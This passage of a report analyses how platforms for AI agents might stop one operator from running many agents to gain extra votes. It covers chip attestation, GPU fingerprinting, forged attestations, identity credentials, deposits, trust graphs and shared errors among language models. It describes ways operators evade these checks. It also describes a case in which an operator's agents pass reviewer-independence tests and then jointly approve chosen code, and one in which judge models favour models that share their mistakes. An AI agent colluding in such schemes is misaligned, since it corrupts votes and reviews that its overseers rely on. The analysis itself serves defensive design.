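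Finally, the rule has to specify which chips count. A server with two main processors and eight AI chips may contain ten keys. Depending on the choice, the firm's two servers could get two, four, 16 or 20 votes.

### Agent Authenticator

A design from November 2026 shows what attestation might look like for individual agents. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, starts from the problem that agents usually log in with secret tokens that other programs on the same machine can read and copy. The design replaces these with keys in secure hardware, modelled on the passkeys people use instead of passwords. A separate program, the authenticator, controls the keys and keeps them away from the agent. To join the trade platform, an agent would go through these steps:

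1. The software that runs the agent asks to register, and the platform sends a nonce.
2. The authenticator creates a key in secure hardware for this agent and this platform, and produces an attestation that includes the nonce.
3. A person reads a plain-language summary of what the agent may do and signs it with their own passkey.
4. The platform checks the attestation and the person's signature, then stores the agent's public key under that person's account.

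Each attestation has an assurance level. At level 0, the key is stored in ordinary software, and at level 2, it is stored in dedicated hardware such as a TPM. At level 3, the hardware also isolates and measures the software running the agent.

Every signature also includes a counter that must increase each time. If it doesn't, someone may have cloned the credential, and the platform revokes it. This check can catch two copies that share one identity, but not one operator who registers ten identities.

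The firm could therefore repeat the four steps ten times on one laptop and get ten keys and ten valid registrations, because the design creates a key for each agent and doesn't limit the number of keys per chip. Ganesan designed it to prevent theft and hold people accountable, not to count machines. To protect privacy, the authenticator can send only the assurance level, without hardware details, so the platform might not see that all ten agents shared a chip.

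The rule from the previous section would fit into the second step. The hardware would send a tag for the platform with the attestation, and the platform would refuse any tag it had already seen. Ganesan suggests future work on anonymous attestation to keep services from tracking devices, and some anonymous attestation methods can produce such tags.

Ganesan hasn't built a full version of the existing design, so there are no measurements of its speed or of how people use it. Although the hardware protects keys from copying, most desktop operating systems can't prove which process requested a signature. The authenticator tries to sign only for programs it started, but someone with administrator rights can defeat that check.

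Ganesan leaves such attackers out of the threat model, which makes sense if the aim is to protect an owner from thieves. In a Sybil attack, the owner is the attacker and usually has administrator rights. The firm could buy ten cheap computers with TPMs, run all ten agents on one server, and have each computer sign for one agent. Even with a tag for every chip, the platform would count TPMs instead of the machines that ran the agents. Requiring level 3 would make this harder, although the language model behind an agent could still run on another machine.

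### Recognising a chip without its key

A decoy with a copy of a chip's key can answer location checks in the chip's place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying the chip by its physical behaviour rather than by its key.

One method fingerprints a chip by making its processing cores race to update a shared counter. An H200 has 132 groups of these cores, and each group reads the counter and increases it. The number a group reads shows its place in the order. Small differences between chips affect the results, so repeating the race many times produces a fingerprint.

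A decoy could store one fingerprint and resend it each time. The program therefore starts from a seed, a number that determines which cores take part in each round and how long they wait. Each seed produces a different fingerprint on the same chip. Somebody records fingerprints for many seeds before the chip is sold, and the verifier later picks a seed it hasn't used.

Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200s, running the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds. They used eight of the ten runs as the recorded fingerprints and tried to identify the chips from the other two. For each test run, they added up its differences from every recorded fingerprint and chose the closest match. They identified the right chip from one run 98.8 per cent of the time, and from the better match of two runs 100 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 98.5 to 100). Each run took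 about 2.9 seconds.

It is unclear how well the method would work on thousands of chips. A platform with 1,000 chips has 499,500 pairs to tell apart. If one pair in 10,000 looked alike, there would be about 50 false matches. The 24 chips in the test make only 276 pairs, too few to show whether false matches are that rare.

Tee and Happel also do not know whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use. Recording the fingerprints could be slow too. Using a new seed every day for five years requires about 1,800 seeds, and running each one eight times would occupy a chip for nearly 12 hours before sale.

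The largest uncertainty is whether an attacker could simulate a chip well enough to predict its responses. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs so that an attacker who defeats some of them may still face one they haven't seen. If the verifier also wants to measure distance, an attacker could hide a move of up to 2,900 kilometres by making the program run 1 per cent faster, which would save 29 milliseconds.

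### Maps of a chip's internal delays

Alpay and Alpay, whose location tests appeared in the previous section, used a different fingerprint, a map of how long each group of cores took to reach various parts of the chip's memory. The map barely changed on one chip during six hours at full load, and its correlation with the first measurement stayed above 0.9997.

Alpay and Alpay report 100 per cent accuracy in telling chips apart, based on 358 sets of measurements on only two chips, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, which are different products with different numbers of cores. The whole study covered five rented chips, each a different model, so it did not test whether delays can separate chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for that claim, which matters most for counting machines because a firm with ten servers would probably buy identical ones.

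The maps are more convincing as a check on the GPU model. An H200's memory is split into two parts and an older V100's isn't, and the difference shows up clearly in the delays. A host who advertised an H200 but supplied a V100 would probably fail the check. But a map that stays the same can be recorded and sent again, so the check would need something like Tee and Happel's seeds to stop a decoy.

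### Why fingerprints need early enrolment

If two agents produce the same fingerprint, they are probably on the same chip. Different fingerprints are weaker evidence that they are on different chips, because the host controls the software that produces the fingerprints. A dishonest host might make one chip look like several by consistently renumbering its groups of cores.

Recording each chip's fingerprint before sale would expose this trick, because the invented chips would match nothing on the list. If the platform recorded whatever each agent sent when it joined, it could not tell which chips were real. Fingerprints can reduce the reliance on secret keys, but a trusted party must still enrol the chips.

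Virtualisation could also interfere with fingerprinting, because owners can divide an H200 into as many as seven parts, each with its own cores, and rent them to different customers. Seven agents on one chip might then produce seven different fingerprints. The verifier would need to measure the whole chip or have a record of every possible division.

### Forged attestations

Confidential computing protects customers from a cloud company's software and most of its staff. Asad and colleagues explain that it still relies on whoever has the running hardware not to physically tamper with it. That assumption may be reasonable for a large cloud company, but it is a poor one for a Sybil attacker, who may own the server and have a strong motive to tamper with it.

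Researchers have repeatedly shown that attestations can be forged:

- In September 2025, researchers disclosed an attack called WireTap on Intel's SGX. They used a forged attestation to join the test network of a blockchain, Secret Network. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that they advised networks not to let just anyone join as a trusted node.
- In October 2025, researchers disclosed an extension of WireTap called TEE.fail, which let them extract keys from newer Intel and AMD systems. Some of the machines were fully updated and had trusted status, according to The Hacker News (2025). The keys could also help attackers run AI workloads without the protections that Nvidia's attestation is supposed to guarantee.
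- In May 2026, Shen and Qin, in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, reported extracting the root secret from AMD's first generation of processors with this form of attestation. Anyone who has that secret can forge reports for any firmware version.
- In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, in *DDRop*, reported forging attestations on Intel's current system for virtual machines.

Allowing only one registration per chip would limit the damage from a stolen key. AMD's certificate for each key includes the chip's identifier, so a stolen key still counts as only one chip. If reports leave out the identifier, one stolen key could sign for any number of supposed machines. The same could happen if ordinary attested software calculated the tags, because an attacker who can forge attestations could replace that software.

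Stolen keys also make extra identities cheaper to maintain. An attacker could extract keys from ten old processors, put them all on one server and throw the processors away. The platform could reject older models, but honest owners of those models would lose their votes.

Even a genuine attestation doesn't guarantee that the platform is talking to the machine it checked. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* described research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden that tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine after the client had verified a legitimate one.

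### Dependence on the manufacturer

Asad and colleagues describe AMD's system as replacing trust in many parties with trust in one. A platform that counts chips must trust AMD not to certify keys for chips that don't exist, because the platform would accept those keys as real machines.

The manufacturer can also withdraw the technology. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) reported in October that Intel's Xeon 7 will be its last processor with SGX. Intel is replacing SGX with a system that protects whole virtual machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. A platform that relies on the tags in Milutinovic and colleagues' scheme would have to find another source for them. Douceur saw this danger in relying on an implicit authority.

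### Earlier attempts at one vote per processor

Bitcoin's puzzles were meant to give each processor roughly one vote, but specialised hardware prevented this. *Utilizing Public Blockchains for the Sybil-Resistant Bootstrapping of Distributed Anonymity Services* (2020) cites mining machines that are each about 100 million times faster than an ordinary PC. Puzzles designed to suit ordinary processors reduce the gap. On two such puzzles, a server was only 7.5 and 12.7 times faster than a desktop PC.

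Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Identity Creation*, reduce it further with verifiable delay functions, whose steps have to run one after another. In every period, each identity receives a calculation based on its own key and a new public random number. It must finish before a deadline that all identities share. Nobody can start early, use one answer for two identities or solve several calculations together for less. If A is how many times faster the attacker's hardware is than an honest member's, keeping s identities for T periods costs at least

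s × T / A

times what an honest member pays for one period. Maleki and colleagues put A at 2 to 8 for ordinary processors and about 28 for a hypothetical specialised chip, compared with 1,000 to 10 million for hash puzzles. They also show why a simple signed message in each period isn't enough. One laptop core could keep about 80,000 identities active that way, but only one with their method.

The method still counts processor cores, not machines. A server with 64 cores, each four times as fast as an honest member's core, could keep about 256 identities active.

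Hardware keys avoid this by counting whole chips or devices. Milutinovic and colleagues also prevent a processor from running several copies of their program at once. The program increases a counter on the processor when it starts and checks the counter before finishing. If another copy has started in the meantime, the counter has changed and the first copy fails.

*Blockene* (2020) applies the same idea to smartphones. Each phone has a key certified by Google or Apple and can have only one identity on the blockchain, so an attacker has to buy a phone for each identity, while honest participants can use the one they already own. Hosted agents don't run on phones, but an operator could use a phone connected to the server to sign for an agent.

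| Scheme | What it counts | How one operator can get more votes |
|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzles | Computing speed | Use specialised hardware |
| Maleki and colleagues | Processor time in each period | Use more or faster cores |
| Milutinovic and colleagues | Processors with SGX | Obtain more processors or forge attestations |
| *Blockene* | Smartphones | Buy more phones |

### The cost of renting machines

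Under a rule of one registration per chip, a firm that wants N identities needs N machines. If it rents them, the bill is

N × hourly rent × hours it has to keep each machine

Rents vary widely, so suppose a suitable server costs $3 an hour, with a one-hour minimum. The firm needs eight votes to outvote its competitors on the trade platform. If the platform checks machines only at registration, the firm can get those votes by renting eight servers for an hour, which costs $24. If the platform instead charged a registration fee of $20 per agent, the firm would pay $160. The check takes about a second, so most of the $24 pays for time the firm doesn't need.

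If the firm can extract the servers' keys, it can keep the identities after returning the servers. The platform should therefore accept only software that never releases its key, and check regularly that the key is still in the same chip. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that does something similar, using fresh nonces to recheck each machine for as long as it is in service.

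With regular checks, the firm has to keep paying for its servers instead of paying once. If the checks come without warning and require an answer within seconds, the firm won't have time to rent a server and start it up, so it has to keep all its servers running, at $2,160 a month each. In the earlier example, a favourable rule was worth $50,000 to the firm. The servers for eight votes would cost more than that only after about 87 days.

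Requiring separate machines also costs honest members money. Ten firms that would otherwise share one server would together pay ten times as much, and they could no longer save money by pausing their agents.

Simultaneous checks matter most when the platform can't identify individual chips, because one machine could then pass under several names in turn. If every chip has a tag, renting eight machines for an hour each costs $24 whether the firm rents them together or one after another. Checking them all at once still makes the attack harder, because the firm has to find eight machines available at the same time.

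These costs depend heavily on the resource. Maleki and colleagues estimate that their method's processor time costs less than one cent per identity per month at current cloud prices. They put more weight on how many processors an attacker must run at once than on the money.

Owners of large server fleets have an even greater advantage. A cloud company with 100,000 servers could register each one between rentals at almost no extra cost. The company would then control 100,000 votes, each backed by a genuine server with its own key and fingerprint.

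## How can agents on different machines be traced to one operator?

Suppose the firm on the trade platform rents ten servers in ten cities and puts one agent on each. Every server has its own key and passes attestation, so a check on machines correctly counts ten, even though all ten serve one customer. To give the firm only one vote, the platform needs evidence of who runs the agents, which neither a chip's signature nor a reply time provides.

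Xia and colleagues list tracing agents on different machines to one operator as an open problem. Services that want one account per person can use proof of personhood, which relies on something a person can't easily duplicate, such as a body or a circle of acquaintances. Xia and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for AI agents, which have no body and whose abilities anyone can copy for almost nothing. They call for a definition of uniqueness suited to agents, perhaps based on a fingerprint of the model, a statement about the operator or a deposit of money.

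An agent can't prove it is a unique person, but the platform only needs to count the people or firms behind the agents, and they are no easier to copy than before. Reid and colleagues propose binding each agent to an accountable person and giving each person at most one root credential. The platform could then limit the number of agents per credential, or let a firm run as many as it likes but give them one vote between them. The second rule is better for honest firms, which may need ten agents for ten jobs.

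A fingerprint of the model would not show whether agents share an operator, because ten unrelated firms using the same model would share a fingerprint and one firm using five models would have five.

### Credentials for people

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, describe one way to tie agents to a person without publishing the person's name:

1. The user stores biometric data with the agent, which checks that its owner is present before it starts work.
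2. An approved institution checks the user's identity and issues a signed credential. The user derives a zero-knowledge proof from it and opens an identity record on a blockchain.
3. The user registers each agent under that record. Anyone can look up which agents belong to the same record.
4. When an agent meets a stranger, it proves that it is running the registered program and shows what its owner allows it to do.

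If the firm's ten agents all pointed to one record, the platform could give them one vote. The second step has to prevent the user from opening more records. If the proof showed only that some institution had checked some real person, one person could open ten records undetected. The proof would also need a tag that stayed the same each time that person registered, like the chip tags in the previous section. All institutions would have to derive the tag from the same fact about the person, or someone who visited two of them would get two tags.

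*Clear Human Web* (2026) describes SyRA, a system that can trace agents on different machines to one operator. It turns a person's existing identity into one pseudonym per context, and nobody can link the pseudonyms across contexts. *Clear Human Web* itself proposes that people vouch for the programs that visit websites on their behalf. A European Union member state would check each person's identity, and each website would receive a limited number of tokens per person in a given period, containing no sensitive information.

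A limit of one token suits a vote, but a shopping site might allow ten. The number of identities available to an operator is then

people whose credentials it can use × identities allowed per credential

which has the same form as the limit on false cars in a vehicle network. With a limit of ten, three cooperative employees could bring in 30 agents.

### Credentials for firms

The voters on the trade platform are companies, so a credential for people would not show which agents belong to the same company. A firm with 500 employees could ask ten of them to vouch for one agent each. The platform would count ten real people, although all ten agents worked for the firm.

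*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) binds agents to organisations instead. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority, and a group of organisations agree to accept one another's certificates. A receiving agent also checks that the organisation named in a certificate runs the authority that issued it. In simulated attacks, one organisation's authority issued a certificate in another's name. Receiving agents refused 75 per cent of these attempts without any protection and all of them with the name check.

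Under this system all ten of the firm's agents would carry the firm's name, so the platform could count names instead of agents. Nguyen and Husain leave the vetting of organisations to an earlier stage, and a Sybil attacker would concentrate on that stage. The firm needs seven extra votes to outvote its competitors. If forming a company costs $500, it could get those votes through seven shell companies for $3,500, far less than the $50,000 that a favourable rule is worth in the earlier example.

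The platform could ask who ultimately owns each company and combine the votes of companies under common control. The firm could get around this by putting shares in friends' names, or by controlling a company through a contract without owning any of it. Some honest cases are also hard to decide, because two subsidiaries of a large group may compete with each other and have good reasons to vote differently.

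### Public registries

Registries let agents find one another and look up one another's records. Xia and colleagues describe two proposed standards for the Ethereum blockchain. One sets up registries for agents' identities and reputations, and the other adds checks on each agent and a risk score from 0 to 100. They conclude that an operator could still register many times. The two standards also lack a common format, so a platform that accepted both might count one agent twice. Only two of the 13 standards aimed directly at AI agents had reached final form.

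A registry can be used to count operators only if somebody has verified who is behind each entry. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* argues against a central registrar, because agents split and disappear at machine speed across platforms that don't trust one another. In its scheme, agents create their own identifiers from keys, which an attacker can also do at negligible cost under its threat model. Each identifier comes with a hash of the model, a record of the agent's behaviour and a signed delegation from a responsible person, but only the delegation points to the operator.

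Copies of an agent could also present the same credential many times, as Otsuka and colleagues warn, but a platform can prevent this by counting credentials instead of connections or messages.

### Deposits

A platform could instead require a deposit for each agent. Members get a deposit back when they leave, unlike a fee, so honest members and attackers alike lose only the use of the money. Suppose the deposit is $10,000 and the interest rate is 6 per cent a year. Holding eight agents' deposits for a month would cost the firm $400 in interest. For the interest alone to exceed $50,000, each deposit would have to be more than $1.25 million.

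Deposits work better if the platform can confiscate them from agents that secretly share an operator. Suppose it catches one such attack in five, cancels the new rule and keeps all eight deposits. Ignoring interest, the firm has an 80 per cent chance of gaining $50,000 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 8D, where D is the deposit. The attack stops paying when

0.2 × 8D > 0.8 × $50,000

or when D is more than $25,000. The platform still needs some other way to discover who runs the agents, and each false accusation would cost an honest member $25,000. Deposits also favour rich operators over poor ones.

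### Networks of trust

SybilGuard and SybilLimit, two systems from the 2000s, need neither a registrar nor a deposit. Like the ranking method proposed for Waze, they assume that false identities have few links to honest participants. Their links represent existing trust between participants, whereas the Waze method uses meetings between drivers.

In SybilGuard, each participant sends routes through the network. Every participant has a fixed random table that determines which link a route leaves by, based on the link it arrived on. A verifier accepts a newcomer if their routes meet, as honest participants' routes usually do. Routes from false identities must cross one of the few links to the honest part of the network, and routes that cross the same link in the same direction follow the same path from there. This limits how many false identities can be accepted through each link.

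With n honest participants, the limit per link grows in proportion to √n × log n in SybilGuard and to log n in SybilLimit. SybilLimit improves on SybilGuard by removing the factor of √n, which is 1,000 for a million participants.

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, say that both systems limit the harm from false identities but do not eliminate it. They cite a proof that no reputation score can be fully Sybil-proof if it treats all participants alike. An attacker can duplicate the whole honest network, and a score that ignores names has to rate each copy as highly as the original. SybilGuard avoids this problem by starting from the verifier's own position in the network.

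These methods need links that are hard to obtain, and such links are difficult to find for AI agents. An agent may deal with thousands of strangers a day, so if every transaction created a link, the firm could buy as many as it needed. Long-term contracts between companies would be better evidence, but honest newcomers have few of them. The firm might also give each of its ten agents a few genuine business partners. All ten would then be well connected, because these methods limit links without checking who owns the agents.

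Trust earned on easy tasks can also carry over to other skills. Xia and Wang tested a system that assigns tasks to agents and uses their records on related skills when direct evidence is scarce. An attacker with a perfect record in one easy skill and no record in the target skill could take over that skill's assignments. Ignoring related skills for agents with no direct record limited this attack but didn't stop it entirely.

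| Method | What it counts | How one operator can get more votes |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials for people | People who pass an identity check | Borrow or rent other people's credentials |
| Credentials for firms | Registered companies | Form shell companies |
| Public registries | Entries | Register again |
| Deposits | Money | Put up more money |
| Trust networks | Links to honest participants | Obtain more links |

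### Rented credentials, privacy and exclusion

Even a perfect identity check can't guarantee that whoever passed it controls the agent. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) discusses World ID, which uses biometrics to give each person one credential, and notes that such guarantees fail if people can resell or share their credentials. If seven people would lend theirs for $20 each, the firm could buy its majority for $140. Lin and colleagues' biometric check protects an owner from thieves, but a willing lender can complete the check for the firm.

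Separate pseudonyms for each platform make lending easier. Someone who never intends to use the trade platform loses nothing by lending their place on it, even if the platform bans their pseudonym. They might be less willing to lend it if they were legally responsible for whatever the agent did, but holding them responsible requires somebody to be able to find out who they are.

The US vehicle certificate system deals with a similar conflict by splitting the power to link a car's pseudonyms between organisations. A platform for agents could do the same, and reveal an identity only after a serious complaint. Lin and colleagues' public links are simpler to check but reveal more. A competitor could watch all of a firm's agents and work out what the firm was buying, even without knowing the firm's name at first.

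Strict checks also shut people out. *Clear Human Web* requires a state-issued identity, which some people don't have. Reid and colleagues mention phone numbers and credit cards as existing ways to limit duplicate accounts, but these usually depend on an earlier identity check, are hard to extend to everyone, and would exclude people without a bank account. Small firms may be unable to prove their ownership in a form that a foreign platform accepts.

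### What behaviour can reveal

An operator who gets past these checks still has to run the agents. If two agents have matching habits, they may have the same operator, much as matching journeys can suggest that two identities belong to one car. Reid and colleagues recommend using such matches to look for clusters of related agents, as online marketplaces do to find fake reviews.

The timing of software updates can help trace agents on different machines to one operator. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports an example from the security company Cequence. In September 2026, a telecoms carrier's websites began to receive a new stream of automated visits disguised as ordinary desktop browsing, which grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. When a new browser version came out, the carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt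 it. The new stream went from almost no use of it to about 98 per cent in 48 hours, which suggested that one operator was updating a fleet of browsers.

That operator was probably a consumer platform that had launched a personal agent the day before the visits began. The agents checked bills and looked at trade-in offers, presumably for many customers. The evidence therefore pointed to the company that ran the software, not to the people giving it instructions. On the trade platform, the same test could wrongly classify seven honest firms as a single operator if they rent agents from one provider.

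Websites also have trouble recognising agents. In one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent. All were failed attempts by attackers to sign in with stolen passwords. These fake visits outnumbered all the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week by about three to two.

At another company, Cequence's behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days. About 82 per cent of that traffic would have passed conventional bot detection. Cequence sells this kind of analysis, and its figures don't include any agents it missed.

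Interaction graphs, which record who deals with whom, can also suggest that agents share an operator. Ten agents that praise one another and rarely deal with anyone else look suspicious, but a manufacturer and its suppliers may also deal mainly with one another. An operator can avoid both kinds of evidence by adding random delays and keeping its agents from dealing with one another until the vote.

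### How often different models make the same mistakes

Agents' answers can also suggest a connection between them. A shared wrong answer is better evidence than a shared right one, which two agents can easily reach independently. Researchers have mostly studied this by comparing language models that had no instructions from an operator.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, 349 models agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did accurate models that had neither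 in common.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend among 130 models. Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so the researchers adjusted for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A simple version of κ records only whether each answer is right or wrong. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of questions if they were independent. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, κ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probability each model gives to each option. More capable models had higher values, even when they came from different developers.

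In the same study, models used as judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes, after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a large Llama model as 67 per cent correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form.

Studies from 2026 show that the results depend heavily on the task. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that when models answered legal questions wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, and those of Claude and Gemini alone had a correlation of 0.74. Typical values among people are 0.1 to 0.3. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and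 Gemini on a different set of 62 tasks, while a group of other models had an average correlation of 0.90.

The largest challenge to these findings concerns the difficulty of the questions. If two students both fail the hardest question in an exam, nobody concludes that one copied from the other. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the kinds of data that Kim and Goel had used, with a standard model of exam results:

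probability of a correct answer = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the language model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how strongly the question separates able models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Once the researchers accounted for difficulty, most of the correlations shrank, and some became slightly negative.

That doesn't settle the matter, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions that expose it just look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation almost disappeared, but it returned when they added more varied models. They conclude that shared mistakes are hardest to measure when nearly all the available models make them.

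*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* avoids this circularity by measuring a question's difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed on it. On one dataset, its nine models, from seven families, scored 72 per cent by majority vote, compared with about 94 per cent for simulated independent judges. Difficulty explained at most about a third of such shortfalls across the datasets. This is good evidence that the models also share mistakes for other reasons, although the questions people disagree on aren't necessarily the ones that are hard for models.

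### Why similar answers don't prove a common operator

Agents from two honest firms will give similar answers if they use the same model with similar instructions. Agents that use different models may too. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which had no announced connection, chose the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. A platform that used shared mistakes to identify copies would have treated agents built on these two models as copies.

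Suppose 1 per cent of the pairs of agents on a platform share an operator. A similarity test flags 90 per cent of those pairs and 10 per cent of the rest, mostly because they use the same model. Only about 8 per cent of the flagged pairs would share an operator. Two agents failing the same questions is also no evidence of a shared operator if nearly every agent gets those questions wrong.

An operator can make its own agents less alike by giving them different instructions. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tested models on reading comprehension while telling them to answer as different kinds of student. Changing only this instruction changed a median of 23 per cent of a model's answers. Of the questions that at least one of a model's "low" and "high" versions got wrong, both versions typically got 57 per cent wrong.

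An operator can also train variants of one model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two judges trained from one small model in the same way but with different random starting points. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. That gap is too small to identify an operator reliably, especially if the operator also uses several unrelated models.

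Similarity is therefore a better reason to investigate agents than to punish them. If ten agents vote alike and make the same unusual mistakes, the platform could ask each for a company registration, much as some of the winners are asked to identify themselves in Conitzer and Yokoo's voting method. Honest firms that share a model could each provide a registration and keep their votes.

### When only the judgements matter

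A review panel needs independent judgements more than separate operators. A convenor can therefore ignore who owns the reviewers at first and test whether the reviewers fail on the same cases.

Adding more models is not enough. On the Colombian legal questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model gave the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

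Comparing reviewers in pairs can also mislead. Suppose three reviewers are each wrong half the time and no two reviewers' errors are correlated. If the third is wrong exactly when one of the first two is right and the other is wrong, the majority is right only 25 per cent of the time. If the third is instead wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, the majority is right 75 per cent of the time.

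*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves a related result, that the rate at which all the models fail together limits any method that picks one of their answers. Among 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all were wrong on 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems. Estimates based on pairs of models predicted only 2.1 to 2.3 per cent. The 5.2 per cent figure is imprecise because it rests on 17 problems.

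Picking models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In one of Chen's tests, the average correlation was 0.53 within a company's family of models and 0.46 between families. In another, it was 0.40 and 0.38. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a real drop in correlation may bring little benefit. If two reviewers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

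p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same false claim 9.8 per cent of the time. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family might reduce the correlation to 0.26 and the shared error rate to 8.2 per cent. But if the replacement accepts 25 per cent of false claims, the shared error rate rises to 9.5 per cent. In tests of 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues found that mixing families reduced the correlation but had almost no consistent effect on how often both models accepted a false claim.

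Another check works without knowing the right answers. The convenor gives two reviewers a pair of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and asks about each claim separately. If both reviewers accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. The check misses cases in which both reject the true claim and accept the false one, so it gives only a minimum for shared mistakes.

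These tests assume that reviewers behave the same way during real work as they do when tested. An operator with several seats could pass the tests by using different models, then have all its agents approve the one piece of code it cared about. So a convenor who accepts outside reviewers also has to limit how many seats each operator can hold.
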